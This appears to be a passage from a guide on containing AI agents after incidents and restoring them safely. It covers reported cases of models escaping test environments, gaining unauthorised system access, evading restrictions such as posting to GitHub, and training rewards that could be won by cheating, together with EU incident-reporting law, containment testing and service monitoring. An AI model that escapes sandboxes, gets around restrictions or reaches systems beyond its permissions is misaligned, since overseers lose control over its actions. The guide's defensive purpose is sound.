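Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. It used the time to add a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments remained paused until a person could review them, and others until the classifier was improved.

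The company had already tried a stricter return process that spring. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could win by cheating. It reinstated flagged environments only after fixing them, and required each fixed one to pass a new review.

Anthropic found that reviewers in that process had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A company that asks staff to approve the return of a workload should therefore check some of their approvals, especially those from staff who are waiting for the workload.

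OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model, which can work on one task for days, more gradually. The company had paused internal access after the model got around several restrictions, including the one on posting to GitHub. It turned those failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of past cases with the new safeguards before restoring limited access.

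OpenAI says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions but doesn't give a number. It rated every action they missed as low severity. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, which some companies would rate as more severe. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, partly because the model's choices vary. A clean replay is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, so the support agent should handle each suspect ticket several times.

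On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. That same day, its responders linked the company's evaluation agents to the attack on Hugging Face. The report covered only limited internal use of one model, and good behaviour there was weak evidence of what agents might do in a test of hacking ability.

After that attack, OpenAI set its strictest conditions for cyber work and for anything involving its Astra models. It also changed the environment the paused workloads would return to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI reduced permanent access rights and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Agents had already shown how to get through the old configuration, so OpenAI did not restore it exactly, though that would have been easier.

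### Changing a system after a serious incident in the EU

Containment and rollback can both destroy evidence, and the EU's AI Act regulates this for high-risk AI systems. *Article 73*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for the most widespread or disruptive incidents.

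After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action without delay. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes".

The provider has to inform the authorities, but the article doesn't require their permission. The restriction is on investigations, so its wording doesn't prevent anyone from blocking a network connection or disabling a credential in the first hour. Wiping an agent's memory to see whether the problem stops is a clearer case of an investigation that alters the system. Before doing that, the provider should save a copy of the memory and inform the authorities. It can inform them quickly because the article allows an incomplete initial report.

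The European Commission consulted on how to apply these rules in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins similarly reads the draft guidance as banning such changes during an investigation unless the provider informs the authorities.

Sources disagree about when Article 73 applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 and postponed only three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the article's duty as in force since 2 August for AI in certain regulated products.

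*Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says the duty applies later, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and law enforcement and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. These dates probably better reflect when the duty will apply in practice, because the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. But the literal text supports the earlier date, so a provider that may be covered would be unwise to rely on the delay.

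The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that providers put on the market before the postponed rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A major redesign after an incident could therefore bring an older system under the Act, but restoring its previous version probably would not.

The company's support agent is probably outside Article 73, since answering tickets and issuing refunds aren't among the uses that Latvijas Banka lists. Makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents under Article 55, according to Digital Policy Alert. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident but may not require reports of future incidents.

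## Checking that risk fell and service survived

By 5 p.m. the company has disabled the shared credential, limited the support agent to the customer in each ticket, and let it start answering tickets again. Staff now want to know whether the risk has fallen and whether the services still work. These questions need different tests, because a good result on one doesn't rule out a problem with the other. If the agent's connection to the records system broke that afternoon, the stray reads would stop, but so would useful answers. A thief could also still be reading records through an account nobody has found, even if every ticket gets an answer on time.

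### Tests of the remaining risk

Staff should try the old credential on every system that ever accepted it, including backup copies and test environments, because a refusal from the main records system isn't enough. Aqua Security found that Trivy's attackers got back in through credentials that had survived a rotation. Staff should also repeat the test later, because some systems take an hour to act on a deletion.

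The records system may refuse a request for the wrong reason. If the tester's laptop isn't on the list of permitted machines, the system will reject any credential sent from it. The tester can rule this out by sending the same request from the same machine with a valid credential, which should succeed.

To test whether an action is blocked, the tester should try it from inside the workload. On the agent's machine, they send a request directly to the agent's tool for the record of a customer who isn't in the ticket. Asking the model to make the request is a weaker test, because the model may decline even if the tool would have carried it out. The record should belong to a fictitious customer added for the test, so that no real customer's data is exposed if the block fails.

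The tester should also stop the small program that filters the agent's requests and check that none reach the records system. The filter should block everything when it fails, because otherwise any crash would end the containment. Cloudflare, by contrast, deliberately lets some of the systems behind its customer services "fail open", which keeps traffic flowing with reduced functionality when a component breaks.

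Someone may also have left a new rule in audit mode, which logs violations without blocking them. Microsoft's *Safe deployment of Azure Policy assignments* advises teams to introduce a rule in this mode and then switch it to deny in a few locations at a time. Automated tests should then check that the rule blocks what it should.

Next, staff look for new accounts, keys, access grants and scheduled jobs by comparing the current lists with a configuration saved before the earliest possible compromise, since a later copy may already include an intruder's account. They also need to check what existing jobs have done, which a search for new accounts would not reveal. In the Trivy attack, a compromised service account triggered the project's own release automation, which published the malicious scanner.

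Someone who did not design the fix should look for other routes to the same harm, because the designer tends to test the routes they already thought of. The company could give a colleague two hours to get the fictitious customer's record through the agent. The colleague might try the search tool, an old export in a shared folder, or another agent with access to the records.

They should also find out what the agent does when a tool fails. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends giving agents alternative tools with equivalent capabilities. These tools keep a service running through an ordinary fault, but after a containment step the agent could use them to bypass the block.

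### What a few failed attempts can prove

Suppose a tester makes three attempts to get past a block and all three fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance s of succeeding, the chance that all three fail is (1 − s)³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, s = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.63.

A block that lets through 63% of attempts would still stop all three test attempts one time in 20. For n attempts, the corresponding share is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). OpenAI resumed its evaluations after its rebuilt package service rejected three outside requests.

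| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even 299 failed attempts are weak evidence that containment will hold against an agent that keeps trying. If the true success rate is 1% and the agent makes another 299 attempts, it has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. For similar evidence that this chance is no more than 5%, the team would need about 58 failed test attempts for every attempt the agent might make.

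These figures also assume that attempts are independent. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so sending one request 300 times is closer to one test than to 300. An agent that adapts changes its approach after each refusal, so its next attempt may be unlike anything the team tested. Testers therefore learn more from trying ten different routes than from trying one route ten times. If the rule permits only a short list of requests, they can learn even more by reading the whole list.

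### Tests of the service

Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source tool for releasing software, recommends measuring delay, errors and saturation, which is how close a system is to its capacity. The company should also count completed transactions, meaning tickets resolved and refunds paid, because an agent could ask every customer to wait without producing any errors.

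A job that can't start produces no errors in the records system. AWS (2021) describes a safeguard for this case in comments to NIST that reprint an article by its engineer Clare Liguori. AWS's deployment system can automatically reverse a change if requests suddenly drop to zero.

Combined figures can hide the failure of one consumer. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which 5% of traffic has an error rate of 20%, but the overall rate is 1%. Google recommends separating the figures for the part of a service that received the change. The support agent's company can also separate its figures by consumer, since each of the four now has its own credential.

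A cache can also hide a failure. When Cloudflare's storage gateway lost its key in March 2025, a cache kept answering many of the reads. Jones reports that the company was adding measurements that bypass the cache. AWS's guidance on agents warns against fallbacks that silently lower the quality of answers, such as a switch to a weaker model. Error rates wouldn't show that drop in quality, so somebody should read a sample of the answers.

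Google warns against simply comparing a service before and after a change, because usage varies so much over time. It prefers to compare two groups at the same time, one with the change and one without. A company containing an agent can rarely do this, because the harm could continue in the unrestricted group. It can instead use earlier Tuesday evenings as the baseline for a Tuesday evening. Later, it can restore the agent's refund tool for only some tickets and compare them with the rest.

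Some consumers won't run while staff are watching, so staff should run a test transaction for each.

| Consumer | Test | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Answer a ticket from the fictitious customer | Unusual or half-finished tickets |
| Nightly export | Run it in full and compare the number of records with the previous night's | Failure of the billing system to read the file |
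| Fraud check | Read recent payments and write a test finding | An unusually large batch |
| Month-end report | Produce last month's report again and compare it with the saved copy | Steps that people do by hand |

Google advises running a trial of a batch job for at least one complete unit of work. Staff's earlier single-record tests did not show whether the export could read all 50,000 records before its session expired. Google also warns that artificial traffic in a billing system might charge real customers, so staff need a test account for testing anything that moves money.

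Logs can miss a job that rarely runs, so staff should also ask owners which jobs aren't due yet and how they would notice a failure. An owner who only looks at a report when an auditor requests it may not notice a failure for months.

### How many requests reveal a rise in errors

Suppose a service normally fails 0.5% of requests and a containment step raises that to 1%. The number of requests needed in each period, before and after the step, is approximately:

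n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real rise (its power). The calculation is 7.85 × (0.004975 + 0.0099) / 0.000025, or about 4,700 requests. At 100 requests an hour, that takes 47 hours.

| Rise in error rate | Requests in each period | Time at 100 an hour |
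|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 0.6% | 86,000 | 36 days |
| 0.5% to 1% | 4,700 | 47 hours |
| 0.5% to 2.5% | 580 | 6 hours |
| 0.5% to 5% | 200 | 2 hours |

A team that stopped after ten hours would typically see five errors in the earlier period and ten in the later one. This is weak evidence that the error rate doubled, because 15 errors would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time even if the rate had not changed.

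The company can shorten the wait if it has months of earlier logs. It then knows the old error rate almost exactly and only has to measure the new one, which takes about 2,000 requests after the change, or 20 hours at 100 requests an hour. However, the older the logs are, the more likely it is that something else has changed.

Alarms designed for busy services may not suit quiet ones. AWS gives the example of a rule that cuts off a dependency when half of its requests fail within 60 seconds. At 100 requests an hour, a typical minute has one or two requests, so a single error could trigger the cutoff. A lasting rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 1% would probably never be noticed.

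### How long to watch after a change

Companies that release software in stages first give the change to a small part of the service, called a canary. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a canary usually runs for a few hours to a day, which is long enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes but not a subtle problem. Spotify sells a tool for such releases, but its claim fits the arithmetic, since at 100 requests an hour, a fivefold rise from 0.5% takes about six hours to detect.

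AWS's typical waiting times depend on how far the change has spread.

| After the change reaches | Minimum wait |
|---|---|
| One machine, or a similarly small share of requests | 1 hour |
| The first region, chosen for its low traffic | 12 hours |
| Each later group of regions | 2–4 hours |

A change typically takes four or five business days to reach every region. AWS also waits for a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to one function, because an hour without traffic wouldn't test the change. Even with an error rate of 3%, 100 requests can all succeed, so this minimum mainly ensures that the new code has run. AWS avoids starting changes at night and on weekends, and many of its teams also avoid Fridays, because engineers respond more slowly at those times.

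In its account of releases on its Azure cloud, Microsoft explains that a wait should cover the periods when different users are active, though it doesn't give times. Office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, so a change that works at noon may fail at 8 p.m. The support agent's company should watch through the 1 a.m. export and the next morning's tickets.

AWS and Microsoft both allow faster releases in an emergency. AWS keeps the stages but shortens the waits. It also asks its most senior engineers to review the change and has people watch it. Microsoft can send a fix for an extremely critical vulnerability to all of Azure at once, though it says such exceptions are very rare. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises teams to plan for emergency releases as well as routine ones.

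Staged waits suit new software because the old version usually works well enough in the meantime. During an incident, the old configuration is the dangerous one, so applying a cut in stages over five days would leave most of the harm in place. The company should apply an urgent cut everywhere it's needed and use the staged waits when relaxing it.

### Outages caused by urgent security work

A team should test even an urgent cut before making it. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare (2025) was protecting its customers from a critical vulnerability in React Server Components, which developers use to build websites. Its engineers gradually released a change that let the company's firewall inspect more of each web request. They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the increase. The tool didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off using a system that sends changes to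 every server within seconds.

Turning it off triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years in Cloudflare's older software. From 08:47 UTC, the affected websites returned errors for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. Automated alerts led the company to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal a minute later.

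Cloudflare's engineers had followed a standard procedure and used a kill switch that had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before. Because nearly every request to an affected site failed, running the change on a small share of servers for a few minutes would probably have exposed the fault. Cloudflare had begun extending gradual release to such changes after a similar outage on 18 November but hadn't finished.

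Ten months earlier, a containment step had directly caused an outage. An operator meant to block a reported phishing site that used Cloudflare's R2 storage service. According to Cloudflare (2025), the operator instead disabled the gateway for the whole service, and every R2 operation failed for 59 minutes. Jobs waiting for R2 also used up shared capacity, which caused jobs sending logs to other destinations to lose up to 4.5% of them.

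An engineer found the cause within half an hour and tried to turn the gateway back on, but the tool for that depended on R2, so Cloudflare had to bring in another team with deeper access. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns of a similar problem, where a company's emergency instructions are stored on the infrastructure that has failed. Before a large containment action, responders should check that their way of reversing it will still work afterwards.

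In response to the February outage, Cloudflare began requiring a second person's approval for unusual shutdowns. After the outages of November and December, it built a system that releases most configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if errors rise. It also set up backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 staff practised using emergency access in April 2026.

### When to relax, hold or tighten

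The company's next decision is due at 10 a.m. By then, at the invented rate of 30 tickets an hour, the agent will have handled about 500 tickets since 5 p.m. Before the incident it made about 20 stray reads an hour, so if its behaviour hasn't changed, there should be about 340 refused requests over those 17 hours. If there are none, something has probably changed, though a ticket the agent hasn't read could still contain a hidden instruction.

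Five hundred tickets are nearly enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 0.5% to 2.5%, but not a rise to 1%. The rollback plan allows a week before the agent can issue refunds without approval again. About 5,000 tickets arrive in that week, which is enough to detect a rise to 1%.

Some release tools combine all their measurements into one score. Spinnaker suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 out of 100 and adjusting it with experience. A combined score can work for service measurements, but it's dangerous for risk tests. If 20 tests counted equally, a system could score 95 and pass even if the one failed test showed that the old credential still worked. The company should count the whole check as failed if any risk test fails.

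| Decision at 10 a.m. | Risk tests | Service tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax: let the agent issue refunds up to $50 with human approval | All passed; staff have fixed the cause; the agent has handled the saved tickets without a stray request | The export finished with a normal number of records; no large rise in errors or delay | Head of security |
| Hold: keep the agent read-only | None failed, but some are unfinished or the cause is unknown | Any result, including a failure | Head of security, who sets a new deadline |
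| Tighten: pause the agent and disable any credential involved | A system accepted the old credential; a tester got the planted record; staff found an unexplained account or job; the log stopped | Any result | On-call engineer, immediately |

If a service test fails, staff should repair the affected job without giving the agent more access. For example, if the fraud check can read payments but can't save its findings, staff should add permission to save them to the fraud check's own credential. If the head of support argues that slow refunds now do more harm than the remaining risk, the head of security should compare the hourly costs again, using the loss staff have measured since the cut.

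In February 2025, Cloudflare closed its incident 76 minutes after R2 recovered, once staff had watched the error rates. It could close the incident that soon because customers use R2 constantly. The company with the support agent has to wait until the month-end report and a fraud check have each run on schedule. The owner of each job confirms the result, and the head of security then closes the incident.
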